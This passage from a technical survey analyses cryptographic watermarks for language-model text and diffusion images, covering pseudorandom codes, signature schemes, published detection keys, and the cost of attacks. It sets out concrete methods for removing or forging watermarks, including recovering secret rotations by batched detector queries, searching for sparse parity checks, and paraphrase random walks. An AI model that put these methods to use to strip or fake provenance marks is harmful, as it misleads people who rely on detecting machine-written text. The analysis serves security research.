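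With the budget above, the last step makes the decoder accept up to 2,000 changes and reject any more, wherever they fall. The tag prevents attackers from getting the decoder to accept a message that was never encoded, because they would have to guess $R_1$. For a 128-bit tag, each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$. Attackers could work out the decoder's answers themselves by comparing the submitted string with the outputs they have already received. The noise-stripping attack on the permuted code would fail here because this decoder measures the distance to the noisy output, which the attacker already has.

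This guarantee holds only against computationally bounded attackers because it relies on a pseudorandom function. An attacker with unlimited time could search for the function's key, compute valid tags for new messages, and make the decoder accept strings far from every output. If the code withstands attackers who know the key, finding the function's key should not make the watermark any easier to remove, because the added steps reject only strings that are outside the budget or have a wrong tag.

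The construction needs a code that can carry $r$, $m$ and the tag, but the adaptively robust parity-check code carries only a single bit. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore use the single-bit code to encode a random seed bit by bit. They stretch the seed into a long pseudorandom string and use it to mask the message, encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code. They then shuffle all the positions with a secret permutation, so an attacker cannot concentrate errors on the block that carries one seed bit. The resulting code is ideal for any $\delta$ below one quarter, and its message length is proportional to the codeword length. A zero-bit code could in principle tolerate more errors, but they write that ideal security at a quarter or above would seem to need new ideas.

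For a watermark, the guarantee concerns codewords, but users see only text, which differs from its codeword wherever the model had too little choice. Suppose that embedding gets 15% of the bits wrong and $\delta$ is 24%. An attacker can still learn the codeword behind one particular text by testing one bit at a time at the threshold, because the detector measures the distance to that codeword. The attacker can then remove the watermark from that text by changing 9% of its bits instead of about 13%. But the attack reveals nothing about the key or any other text, because in the ideal world every codeword is an independent random string.

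When the encoding key is public, an attacker can make codewords without asking the encoder, so the ideal decoder's list of stored strings is incomplete. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore define a weaker goal, *CCA security*, named after security against chosen-ciphertext attacks in encryption. In the comparison world, only the codewords that the attacker requests are random strings, and the actual decoder handles every query that is not close to one of them. The construction is nearly the same but uses a public hash function instead of the keyed one. The proof treats this function as truly random, so an attacker can produce a string that decodes only by computing the hash for its message and seed. Someone who watched the attacker's hash computations could therefore answer every decoder query without the detection key, so the attacker learns nothing from the answers.

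Public encoding greatly reduces robustness. The encoder can no longer shuffle the positions secretly, so an attacker can aim all the errors at the part that carries the seed. Alrabiah and colleagues instead use a transformation that tolerates errors in at most 1/32 of the bits, about 3%, however good the underlying code is. They think a better transformation may exist.

### Batches of queries against image watermarks

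Image watermarks show how much hiding the decision rule protects a watermark, and how queries can uncover that rule. Gunn, Zhao and Song's watermark hides its codeword in the signs of the 16,384 random numbers from which Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates an image. The detector recovers the signs by running the model approximately backwards. Codewords look random, but an attacker who can also run the model backwards can recover the signs and flip those of the numbers closest to zero.

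This requires a far smaller change than adding random noise. For normally distributed numbers, flipping the easiest 40% of the signs takes a change with about 19% of the list's vector length. Random noise needs about three times the list's vector length to flip as many, by Lee and Chang's formula $\tan(\pi\tau)$ for flipping a share $\tau$.

An earlier defence rotates the whole list by a secret matrix before generating the image. The attacker then cannot tell which changes flip a sign. Its designers proved that an efficient attacker who sees any number of watermarked images, but has no access to the detector, does no better than random noise. Lee and Chang show how an attacker with detector access can recover the matrix:

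1. Choose a noise level at which a small share of noisy copies will escape detection.
2. Add many different random noises to a watermarked sample and submit all the copies at once.
3. Keep the noises that escaped. They lean slightly towards the hidden directions, because a noise that escaped must have flipped enough signs.
4. Extract these directions with independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals.

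The defence uses the same matrix for every image, so recovering it once exposes every image. The attack needs at least on the order of $d^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 16{,}384$ that is about 270 million queries, and Lee and Chang call the attack computationally prohibitive at such sizes. They nevertheless demonstrate that a polynomial-time attacker can approximate the matrix significantly better than random guessing, so the earlier guarantee does not extend to attackers who can query the detector.

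Batches of queries are worth studying because a provider usually limits queries per account. An attacker can divide a batch among many accounts, but a search in which each query depends on the last answer has to run in sequence.

Their replacement changes part of the rotation for every image. Half of the list carries a codeword that encodes a fresh random number, $r$. A pseudorandom function computes the signs of the other half from $r$, and that half's rotation also depends on $r$. A long-term secret rotation then mixes the two halves. The detector undoes the long-term rotation, decodes $r$, rebuilds the one-time rotation and checks the remaining signs.

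The first half must tolerate more errors than the second, by at least $\sqrt{\ln d \,\ln\ln d \,/\, d}$, or about 3.7 percentage points at this size. With this margin, the check on the second half almost always fails first as an attacker adds noise. The detector's answers therefore depend on a rotation that the provider never uses again, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the long-term one.

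Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker with batched queries can do noticeably better than random noise $\sqrt2$ times as large as the attacker's own change. The factor arises because an attacker might separate the two halves and put all the noise into one, which spreads the same total length over half as many numbers and makes each change $\sqrt2$ times bigger. If the detector fails once 40% of the signs are flipped, the attacker needs a change at least about 2.2 times the length of the list, compared with 0.19 when the signs are exposed. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who adapt each query to previous answers, and it assumes limited computing power because of the pseudorandom function.

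### What a published key costs

Some people who want to test a text cannot or should not ask the provider. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a summary of their medical record is machine-written but doesn't want to send it to a company. It also describes a provider accused in court of having generated inappropriate text. The court can hardly rely on that provider to say whether the text carries its watermark.

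Publishing the detection key solves both problems, but Christ and Gunn's code, for example, would not remain robust. The codes of Christ and colleagues are strongly adaptively robust, so they tolerate as many edits after publication as before. For text, though, their theorem doesn't cover prompts that depend on the key, which anyone can write once the key is public.

Publishing the key is meant to let anyone detect the watermark, so no public scheme can be undetectable to people who hold the key. The argument that undetectability protects text quality still largely holds, because ordinary measures of quality do not use the key.

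The larger risk is forgery. Because the key of a permuted code can also be used to encode, a forger with the published key can run any open model and produce text that the detector attributes to the provider. Fairoze and colleagues warn that attackers could produce so much falsely marked text that nobody trusts the detector. The provider would also be unable to disown text it did not generate.

Giving the encoder and decoder separate keys doesn't prevent forgery. Christ and Gunn's code does this, but anyone who has the parity checks can solve linear equations for strings that pass all of them.

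Forgers can also mark an existing text by editing it, and this takes few edits because the detector must tolerate many errors in low-entropy text. Suppose the detector accepts texts in which up to 47% of the bits disagree with a codeword, because embedding alone causes that many errors. In an unrelated human text, about 50% disagree, so the forger only has to correct 3% of the bits, or 510 of the 17,000 in a text of 1,000 tokens. If every word has eight acceptable synonyms with unrelated labels, the best of them matches the codeword in about three more bits than the original word. Replacing about 175 words is therefore enough.

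Soundness offers no protection here, since it covers only text produced independently of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that honest writers can lose this protection too, even if the key stays secret. If someone reads a watermarked answer and rewrites it thoroughly, the new text may still correlate with the key, so the standard guarantee against false positives no longer applies.

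### Signing the text

Digital signatures separate the power to test from the power to write. The owner of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but no efficient attacker can sign a new message. Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the text itself:

1. The model writes a block of $\ell$ tokens in the normal way. This block is the message.
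2. The provider hashes the block, signs the hash and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. It then masks the result with a second hash of the block, so that the bits look random.
3. For each of these bits, the provider samples the next $\ell$ tokens repeatedly until a third hash of them equals the bit. This takes two attempts on average.

The detector slides along the text and treats each block in turn as a possible message. It recomputes the bits from the blocks that follow and checks the signature with the public key. The error-correcting code is needed because some passages are predictable. After "the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the model will write "Rex" whatever that word's hash is, so the provider accepts a few wrong bits.

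Long blocks keep the text natural. If a block has 16 bits of entropy, the hash splits the model's probability almost evenly between 0 and 1, with an error of at most about 0.8 percentage points in nearly every case. If each token has one bit of entropy, each bit of the signature takes 16 tokens, and an encoded signature of 400 bits takes 6,416 tokens, or several thousand words. The provider can put several bits into each block, but this takes more attempts and makes the split less even.

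The guarantee against removal requires 12,832 consecutive unaltered tokens, twice the length of a message and its signature, so that at least one complete message and signature are left intact. The attacker may change everything else. A detector that tries every position will then find the intact signature, whatever the attacker knows or can compute. But an attacker can defeat the watermark with very few edits, because changing a single word in a signed block changes its hash and invalidates the signature.

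The guarantee against forgery is that any flagged text shares at least $\ell$ consecutive tokens with a genuine output, since otherwise someone would have signed a new message without the signing key. In Fairoze and colleagues' construction, a forgery can still be almost entirely new text, although they take the guarantee to mean that it must consist overwhelmingly of genuine text. A forger can copy one 16-token message and read the masked signature bits from the blocks that follow it. All three hash functions are public, so the forger can then use any other model to write new blocks that hash to the same bits. The detector flags the resulting 6,400 tokens of the forger's own text because the signature on the 16 copied tokens is valid.

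### Signatures that tolerate edits

A single edit invalidates an ordinary digital signature, but a watermark has to survive many edits. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for a detector that accepts a text if and only if it is close to an output the attacker received from the watermarked model. The "if" direction is robustness and the "only if" direction is *unforgeability*. Both must hold against an efficient attacker who has the verification key and any number of outputs.

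The scheme uses a *property-preserving hash*, a short summary of a text that lets anyone check whether another text is close to it. To sign a block $y$, the provider computes its hash $h(y)$, signs the hash with an ordinary signature scheme to get $\tau$, and uses the pair $(h(y), \tau)$ as the signature. To check an altered block $\zeta$, the verifier first checks $\tau$ and then uses $h(y)$ and $h(\zeta)$ to decide whether the two blocks are within the allowed distance.

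A forger must either forge an ordinary signature on a new hash or reuse a signed hash $h(y)$ for a distant text, and both are hard. Reusing a hash requires finding two distant texts that the hash comparison wrongly marks as close. The property-preserving hash is designed so that no efficient attacker can do this, even one who knows the hash function.

The watermark is a chain in which each block of text hides the signature of the block before it. The verifier looks for a run of $r$ blocks in which every signature is valid. Hiding the signatures requires a robust way to embed messages in text, which a pseudorandom code provides. The signatures prevent false positives, so the embedding method does not have to.

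The last block of a run carries a signature, but no later block vouches for it. A forger can therefore take $r-1$ genuine blocks and attach one block of their own that hides the right signature, if the embedding method is public. This is the same gap as in the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, reduced to one block. Longer runs make the gap smaller in proportion, but they also make the watermark easier to remove, because an attacker only has to ruin one block in every $r$. If each block tolerates changes to 10% of its bits, the trade-off is:

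| Blocks per run ($r$) | Share of a flagged run that must be close to genuine text | Share of the whole text that an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | about 5% |
| 5 | 80% | about 2% |
| 10 | 90% | about 1% |

These figures are for substitutions. A deletion shifts the rest of its block, so one deleted word in every run can be enough to break the watermark. Lin and colleagues expect signatures that tolerate a limited edit distance to be achievable.

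The hash also lets the verifier reconstruct the original block from the altered one, and Lin and colleagues prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance can do this. They call a watermark with this feature *recoverable*. A teacher could compare the model's original wording with a student's version and judge how much the student contributed. A published key would presumably also let strangers recover words that a user had deliberately replaced.

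Recovery implies a minimum size for the hash. To identify $y$ among all the blocks within a share $\delta$ of $\zeta$, the hash needs roughly

$$\big(-\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)\big)\cdot n$$

bits for a block of $n$ bits. For $\delta = 5\%$ this is $0.29n$, and for 1% it is $0.08n$. The next block has to carry all of it, but text with one bit of entropy per 17-bit token label has only $0.06n$ bits of entropy. The scheme therefore can't protect such text against changes to even 1% of its bits. Lin and colleagues assume a model with sufficiently high entropy. Counting changed tokens instead of changed bits would help, since a 1% budget would then cost about a quarter of a bit per token, though much of the remaining entropy would have to go to error correction.

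Lin and colleagues build two versions of their watermark. The one with a secret verification key uses ideal pseudorandom codes and tolerates a constant share of substitutions. The one with a public key embeds its signatures by the method of Fairoze and colleagues, so the share it tolerates shrinks as the blocks grow. A strongly adaptively robust code should be able to replace that method. The provider would publish the code's key and keep only the signing key secret. Forgers could then embed any message in a text, but they could not produce a valid signature to embed. The resulting detector would be public, tolerate a constant share of edits by attackers who have the published key, and resist efficient forgers. The text would still need enough entropy to carry the signatures.

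### Why unlimited computing always allows forgery

No scheme with a public verification key can be unforgeable against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker can run the public detector on every text of a given length until it accepts one. Such a text must exist, because the detector has to accept the model's own watermarked outputs. The attacker has received no outputs from the model, so the accepted text isn't close to any they received and counts as a forgery.

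If the watermark uses signatures, a computationally unbounded attacker can forge it on a message of their choice. They write the message, try the $2^{400}$ possible signatures until one verifies, and hide that signature in the text that follows.

The same search may fail to break robustness, because the text it looks for may not exist. To remove a watermark, the attacker needs a text that the detector rejects and that is within the edit budget of a genuine output. A designer can choose a detector for which almost no genuine output has such a text. The designer cannot rule out forgeries in the same way, because a detector must accept some texts to detect the watermark at all.

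If the verification key is secret, an attacker can test candidates only by querying the detector, and each blind guess succeeds only at the false positive rate. The scheme can then be unforgeable even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only until the outputs the attacker has seen reveal enough to determine the key. After that, the attacker can find the key and search for forgeries without querying the detector. If the key is short, a few outputs are enough.

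## What the hardness assumptions are worth at real text lengths

The proofs don't give the numbers that determine whether a real attacker can find a detection key. Polynomial-time guarantees describe only what happens as codewords grow, so they don't rule out an attack that takes one second at a particular length. With 17-bit labels, a 1,000-token answer has 17,000 bits, and at that length designers have to count the steps an attack would take.

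A scheme has $b$ bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^b$ steps, and cryptographers usually want 128. A computer that performs ten billion steps per second would take a little over a day for $2^{50}$ steps and about 30,000 years for $2^{73}$. No realistic number of machines could perform $2^{128}$ steps.

### Why an attacker can always search for sparse checks

With $r$ secret checks on $t$ positions each, and a share $p$ of the bits wrong, Christ and Gunn's detector works when $\tfrac12 b^t > r^{-1/4}$, where $b = 1-2p$ is the bias. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, corrected a slip in the original calculation and derived the limit

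$$t < \frac{\tfrac14\log_2 r - 1}{\log_2(1/b)}.$$

Since $r$ is at most $n$, the limit keeps $t$ to $O(\log n)$, so an attacker can always test every possible check in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

The table applies the limit to an answer of 17,000 bits. The original threshold is higher than necessary, so the last two columns assume a more sensitive detector with a threshold only seven standard deviations above chance.

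| Wrong bits | Longest check, original threshold | Possible checks | Longest check, sharper threshold | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | $2^{181}$ | 27 | $2^{286}$ |
| 10% | 7 | $2^{86}$ | 13 | $2^{150}$ |
| 20% | 3 | $2^{40}$ | 5 | $2^{63}$ |
| 30% | 1 | 17,000 | 3 | $2^{40}$ |
| 47% | none | – | 1 | 17,000 |

A parity check on one position fixes that bit, which anyone would notice after a few outputs. So at this length the code can't both be secret and tolerate many errors. An attack that takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps is a threat here because the constant in front of $\log n$ shrinks quickly as the error rate rises. With a constant of 1, the attack would take about $2^{197}$ steps.

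### The image watermark with three-position checks

Gunn, Zhao and Song's image watermark uses 16,384-bit codewords. A search for three-position checks covers $n^3 = 2^{42}$ combinations, or about 4.4 trillion. That count includes each set of three positions six times, so there are about 733 billion distinct candidates.

Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.4% in codewords recovered from such images. At that rate a true check holds about 81% of the time and a false one half the time, so an attacker without the key needs only around 140 watermarked images to separate the true checks from 733 billion false ones. If each test takes a dozen steps, the whole search takes about nine trillion steps, or a quarter of an hour of computing.

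### What Wang and colleagues broke, and at what cost

Wang and colleagues assume a better-equipped attacker, who has the encoding key. They describe three attacks:

- The first recovers a few of the secret checks, which is enough to recognise watermarked output.
- The second also recognises watermarked output, but it exploits a flaw in the way that existing implementations generate keys.
- The third removes the watermark. It finds the random errors that the encoder added, so that the attacker can avoid cancelling any of them.

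For text, they allow codewords of up to $2^{17}$ bits, enough for 4,096 tokens of at most 32 bits each. The table gives their estimates at that length as powers of two.

| Positions per check | Errors tolerated | Listing every check | Recovering some checks | Exploiting a flawed key | Finding the encoder's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| 5 | 18% | 78 | 37 | 27 | 74 |
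| 7 | 14% | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| 10 | 10% | 148 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| 14 | 7% | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

With three-position checks, an attacker recognises the watermark after about $2^{22}$ steps, which takes less than a thousandth of a second. The encoding key roughly halves the exponent of the search. Longer checks raise that search to $2^{100}$ steps, but at that length the code tolerates only 7% errors, and finding the encoder's errors takes as many steps as before. Wang and colleagues therefore put the security of the text scheme at no more than 75 bits for any check length.

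For image watermarks with checks on three to seven positions, recovering some of the checks takes between $2^{22}$ and $2^{45}$ steps. The scheme therefore has less than 46 bits of security even with seven positions, which its designers suggest for cryptographic undetectability. Computing $2^{45}$ steps takes about an hour. Storage is harder, since the attacker has to hold about 450 billion intermediate results, or several terabytes. Finding the encoder's errors takes between $2^{49}$ and $2^{57}$ steps.

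The estimates for finding the encoder's errors are probably too high. They are based on $n^3$ steps per attempt, or $2^{51}$ for text, but an attempt only has to solve for the 48 to 202 columns of the encoding key, which takes at most about $2^{23}$ steps. With around $2^{22}$ attempts, the total is between $2^{38}$ and $2^{45}$ steps, which one computer can do in about an hour. In the image scheme, the encoder flips fewer than 2% of the bits, so between 150 and 24,000 attempts are enough.

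The figures for flawed keys need the opposite correction. The published routine for text picks all but one position of every check from the same 1% of the codeword, so two short checks often share all of those positions, which ties together two bits of the noise-free codeword. Nearly every key has this flaw at three or four positions per check, about one in 15 at five, and about one in 830,000 at seven. The computation listed in the table includes searching for a flawed key, which makes sense for an attacker willing to break any one of a million providers. At five or more positions, an attacker targeting one particular provider will usually face a sound key.

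Wang and colleagues also claim that finding the encoder's errors defeats stronger definitions of robustness, including the adaptive one of Alrabiah and colleagues. That can't be right for a code with the parameters in the adaptive proof, which already allows for an attacker who avoids all the encoder's errors. The attack works on codes whose parameters don't allow for such an attacker. But the adaptive proof requires trillions of checks even for modest edit budgets, which is impossible at real text lengths, so the claim is closer to true in practice than in theory.

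### Tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues ran the two recognition attacks on output from real models. For text they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 1,024 tokens per response and 18-bit labels, or 18,432 bits per response. For images they used Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 128 keys per setting, 16 watermarked texts or images per key, and the same number of unwatermarked ones for comparison.

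| Output and check length | Attack | Keys on which it worked | Watermarked output recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 3 | Recovering checks | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Text, 4 | Recovering checks | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Text, 3 | Flawed key | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Text, 4 | Flawed key | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Images, 3 | Recovering checks | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Images, 4 | Recovering checks | 79% | 66% | 4% |
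| Images, 3 | Flawed key | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Images, 4 | Flawed key | 2% | 100% | 0% |

The recognition rates count only keys on which the attack worked. The attacker has to run the image model backwards, but a provider may keep that model secret. An attacker who used Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead did almost as well as one with the right model. With the older version 1.5, recognition by recovered checks fell to 61%, though recognition by the flawed keys was still 95%.

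In a removal test on 100 watermarked images with three-position checks, an attacker who could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels removed the watermark from 67% of the images. The removal rate was 89% at 12 levels and 96% at 16.

Removal was tested only on text that was close to unreadable, because the detector could not find a watermark in readable text.

### Real text has too little entropy for the decoder

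To see how much entropy the text scheme needs, Wang and colleagues varied the model's *temperature*. At 1.0 the model uses its own distribution, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. With three-position checks, the original decoder found no watermark at 1.0 or 1.2. At 1.4 it found one in 60% of the responses, but the text kept switching between languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 detection improved further, but the text became nearly unreadable.

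The limit on check length explains this. For 1,024 tokens and three-position checks, the original decoder tolerates about 22% wrong bits. At a temperature of 1.8, the measured error rate was 20%, half from the encoder and half from embedding. Text with one bit of entropy per token has an error rate of 47%.

Much of that 47% comes from the 17-bit labels. If each token instead had a random one-bit label, and there were always two equally likely next tokens, their labels would differ half the time, and the model could choose the one that matches the codeword bit. The rest of the time both tokens would have the same label, which would match the bit with probability one half. On average, 25% of the labels would be wrong. Entropy is uneven in real text, which raises the error rate. If every third token is chosen from eight equally likely tokens and the others are forced, the average is still one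 bit per token, but 38% of the labels are wrong.

For three-position checks, the number needed for a signal five standard deviations above chance is $25/b^6$, and a codeword must have more bits than it has independent checks. That gives the shortest text in which the watermark can show up, before the encoder adds noise and before anyone edits:

| Labels | Where the entropy is | Wrong bits | Tokens needed |
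|---|---|---|---|
| 17 bits | One bit in every token | 47% | 35 million |
| 1 bit | One bit in every token | 25% | 1,600 |
| 1 bit | Three bits in every third token | 38% | 124,000 |

One-bit labels make detection work in the middle row, but they also shorten the codeword, which leaves an attacker fewer possible checks to search. With 1,600 positions there are only about 680 million sets of three, which a laptop can test in seconds.

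Mazor and colleagues prove that low-entropy text can be watermarked in principle. Their scheme embeds the watermark in tokens instead of bits, and requires only that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage carry one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary. By their account, earlier constant-rate schemes, including the one by Christ and colleagues, need entropy proportional to the number of bits in a token label. Assuming the strong form of LPN, their watermark survives random substitutions in any share of the tokens below one half.

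"Random" here means that the attacker first fixes a distribution of replacements for every word in the vocabulary, and chance then decides which tokens to replace. This covers swapping in synonyms or blacking out words, but not an attacker who chooses which tokens to replace. Assuming the permuted codes conjecture, Mazor and colleagues also get robustness to a small constant rate of edits that an attacker chooses, again at constant entropy.

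These guarantees apply only to "sufficiently long" passages, and they are subject to the same trade-off between check length and errors as the underlying code. So they remove the dependence on vocabulary size but probably don't solve the problem in the table.

Other work assumes enough entropy. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudorandom codes to let a provider issue detection keys that work only on certain topics. Its definition requires that, if an attacker changes less than a share $\delta$ of the output, the recovered bits differ from the embedded ones in less than a share $2\delta$. This has to hold even for unedited text, so with $\delta = 10\%$ embedding must cause less than 20% errors. The paper restricts the scheme to prompts whose output has enough entropy to meet this condition. At 17 bits per label,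 that restriction excludes nearly all prose.

### Proposed repairs

Wang and colleagues propose a fix for each attack. The flaw in the keys is the easiest to fix. Their routine draws every check from the whole codeword and derives the encoding key afterwards, which makes coinciding positions very unlikely. Generating a key then takes on the order of $n^3$ steps instead of $n^2$, but a provider only has to do this once.

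The recommended defense against an attacker recovering the checks is to use longer checks and longer codewords. Reaching 128 bits of security takes a codeword of about $2^{32}$ bits with nine positions per check, $2^{26}$ with eleven, $2^{23}$ with thirteen and $2^{20}$ with fifteen. At 17 bits per token, the $2^{20}$-bit codeword needs about 62,000 tokens of text, and by the limit above it tolerates only about 8% wrong bits.

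Only greater length makes the removal attack harder. At $2^{24}$ bits, they estimate that the attack takes at most $2^{122}$ steps for every check length, so 128 bits of security requires a length of more than $2^{24}$ bits. At 17 bits per token, $2^{24}$ bits is about a million tokens. GPT-4.1 has the longest output limit of the models they cite, at 32,768 tokens, and the largest image representation they consider has $2^{16}$ positions. If each attempt takes only the steps the linear algebra requires, $2^{24}$ bits would give around 75 bits of security, and 128 would require a much greater length still.

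For images, Wang and colleagues advise adding more encoder noise and dropping the decoder that recovers a hidden message with belief propagation, an iterative method that works only if checks stay short. Images have far more room for a watermark than text because nearly every position is a free choice. They think practical image watermarks of this kind may remain possible, with weaker undetectability.

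A provider can also keep the encoding key secret, which stops all three attacks as described. An ordinary chatbot watermark doesn't require a public encoding key. The attacker must then go back to searching through outputs, which still takes little computation for three-position checks.

A 128-bit target may be stricter than watermarks need. It comes from encryption, where one break can expose state secrets, and few people would spend a thousand years of computing to remove a watermark from an essay. But the three-position settings are too weak by any reasonable standard.

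### The permuted code at the same lengths

The codes of Christ and colleagues contain no sparse checks to search for, but their edit budget for text is only about $\alpha^7$, where $\alpha$ measures the entropy per binary token. This estimate leaves out a constant factor and powers of logarithms, so the values below show only how fast the budget shrinks as $\alpha$ falls.

| $\alpha$ | $\alpha^7$ | One edit per |
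|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bit |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 128 bits |
| 0.1 | $10^{-7}$ | 10 million bits, or about 590,000 tokens |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the seemingly usable budget is one edit in 128 bits, but the hidden constant could reduce it to one in a billion. The theorem also needs $8\alpha$ bits of entropy per position, which rules out the first two rows. Prose with one bit of entropy per 17-bit label has an $\alpha$ of about 0.007, so $\alpha^7$ is around $10^{-15}$, or one edit in more text than anyone will ever read.

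The hardness assumption doesn't support the secrecy of this version at real text lengths either. Christ and colleagues set the degree of the hidden polynomial to $n^{1/(s+1)}$, where $s$ is the number of values grouped into one symbol. At $\alpha = 1/8$, $s$ is 32,768, so the polynomial reaches degree 2 only when $n$ is at least $2^{32{,}769}$. Below that, the codewords are straight lines, so any three values of a codeword satisfy a linear equation, and the conjecture was not meant to cover such codes. Better parameters surely exist, but the proof uses these.

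The simpler code for edits, without grouping, does fit into an ordinary answer. With $n = 1{,}024$ it produces 20,480 bits, or about 1,200 tokens. The polynomial then has degree 4, so any six of its values are related, and it is unknown how well the relabelling hides this. To stay within the code's edit budget, embedding would have to get fewer than one bit in 800 wrong, so nearly every bit of the text has to be a fair coin flip.

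The code for substitutions looks most usable, especially for images. It tolerates errors in almost a quarter of the positions, and the image tests measured an error rate of 7.4%. But nobody can yet quantify its secrecy. If attacks need $2^{n^c}$ steps, as Christ and colleagues suggest, then with $n = 16{,}384$ positions, $c = \tfrac12$ would mean $2^{128}$ steps, and $c = \tfrac14$ would mean $2^{11}$, or about two thousand.

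### When a bounded attacker holds the key in practice

When each check involves three positions, an attacker who can find a few checks can find all of them. Given the encoding key, finding them all takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, or a few hundred million for the image scheme. The attacker then knows the detection key, so robustness proofs that rely on its secrecy no longer apply.

How much the key helps an attacker depends on the check length. In the image scheme, an average position belongs to about three checks, so flipping one bit breaks at most three on average. At the original threshold, an attacker has to flip about 17% of the bits without the key and about 7% with it. The published routine for text is much more fragile, because every check depends on the same 1% of positions. An attacker who randomises those positions removes the signal by changing only 0.5% of the bits. In a codeword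 of $2^{17}$ bits, these changes fall in about 630 different tokens, so the attacker still has to change 8% of the text.

A person who wants to remove a watermark doesn't have to find the key themselves, because a provider uses one key for many outputs and anyone who recovers it can publish it or sell a tool that contains it. The relevant computing power is therefore that of the best-equipped party with a reason to look for the key, which could be a rival company or a university group. Nearly anyone with a computer can run $2^{50}$ steps, and some governments and large firms can run $2^{73}$. For Christ and Gunn's code at the length of a chatbot answer, only settings that tolerate about 10% wrong bits or fewer are out of reach of a search through outputs, and ordinary prose exceeds that error rate before anyone edits it.

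## Attackers who rewrite the text instead of editing it

An attacker can find the key of a code with short checks in hours of computing at most, but can also remove a watermark without the key by having another language model reword the text, which takes seconds per page. The robustness proofs so far don't cover this attack, because they limit how much the attacker can edit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls such schemes *weak* watermarks, since they resist only a specified set of changes. A *strong* watermark would resist every change that an efficient attacker can make without badly damaging the text. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has a few abilities that sound modest.

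### A random walk over good answers

The attacker in this theorem doesn't have to keep the meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, it is enough to end up with any essay that would earn the same grade. A function $Q(x,y)$ scores the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ between 0 and 1. An attacker who starts from a watermarked answer $y$ succeeds by producing some $y'$ that the detector misses and that satisfies $Q(x,y') \ge Q(x,y)$. The theorem assumes that:

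- the attacker can judge quality, which means computing $Q$ for any answer;
- the attacker can make small random changes, such as replacing a few neighbouring words, and each change preserves the quality with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon_{\text{pert}}$;
- the changes *mix*, so that a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other, and the starting point no longer affects where the series ends.

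The attacker makes one change at a time and undoes any that lowers the quality below that of the original. Because the changes mix, the distribution of the final text depends only on how the attacker makes changes, so the final text is independent of the key. Soundness, the guarantee that protects human writers from false accusations, then applies to the attacker's text too, and the detector flags it with probability at most its false positive rate $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

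The theorem puts the attacker's chance of success at about

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}}{2},$$

after a number of attempted changes proportional to $t_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{pert}}$, where $t_{\max}$ is the time the walk needs to mix. For a false positive rate of 10%, the chance is 45%. The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes mixing only among answers at least as good as the median output, and half of the outputs are worse than that. If the changes also mix among weaker answers, the chance approaches $1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

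This attacker runs in polynomial time (as long as $t_{\max}$ is polynomial), has no key and doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses. An earlier impossibility result by Sato and colleagues required an attacker with unlimited time who could sample from the unwatermarked model. The code of Christ and colleagues withstands unlimited computing and a leaked key, but this much weaker attacker defeats it because the walk ends far outside the edit budget. This doesn't contradict their proof, which only covers edits within the budget, and they cite the theorem as their reason for having one.

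Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, using a much weaker model to make the changes. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Among only the texts on which the attack succeeded, GPT-4 rated the altered versions worse by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

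### The cost of judging quality

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so even the watermarked model could serve as the judge. Their attack depends heavily on the judge. When the weaker model wrote 40 continuations without a judge, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the accuracy of such judges. The researchers altered watermarked answers in up to 20 steps, asked people whether the quality had survived, and compared 795 of their verdicts with those of automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77%, which reflects both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It was also too expensive for an attack with many steps. In attacks that used two cheaper judges, people found the quality intact in only 48% and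 40% of texts after 150 steps.

These errors accumulate over a long walk, which is an obstacle for the attacker, but one specific to the models of early 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough, and any improvement in automatic grading helps the attacker.

### Whether small changes can reach every good answer

The mixing assumption is harder to defend. Harel-Canada and colleagues quote the standard bound on the mixing time,

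$$t = O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\cdot\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}}\right),$$

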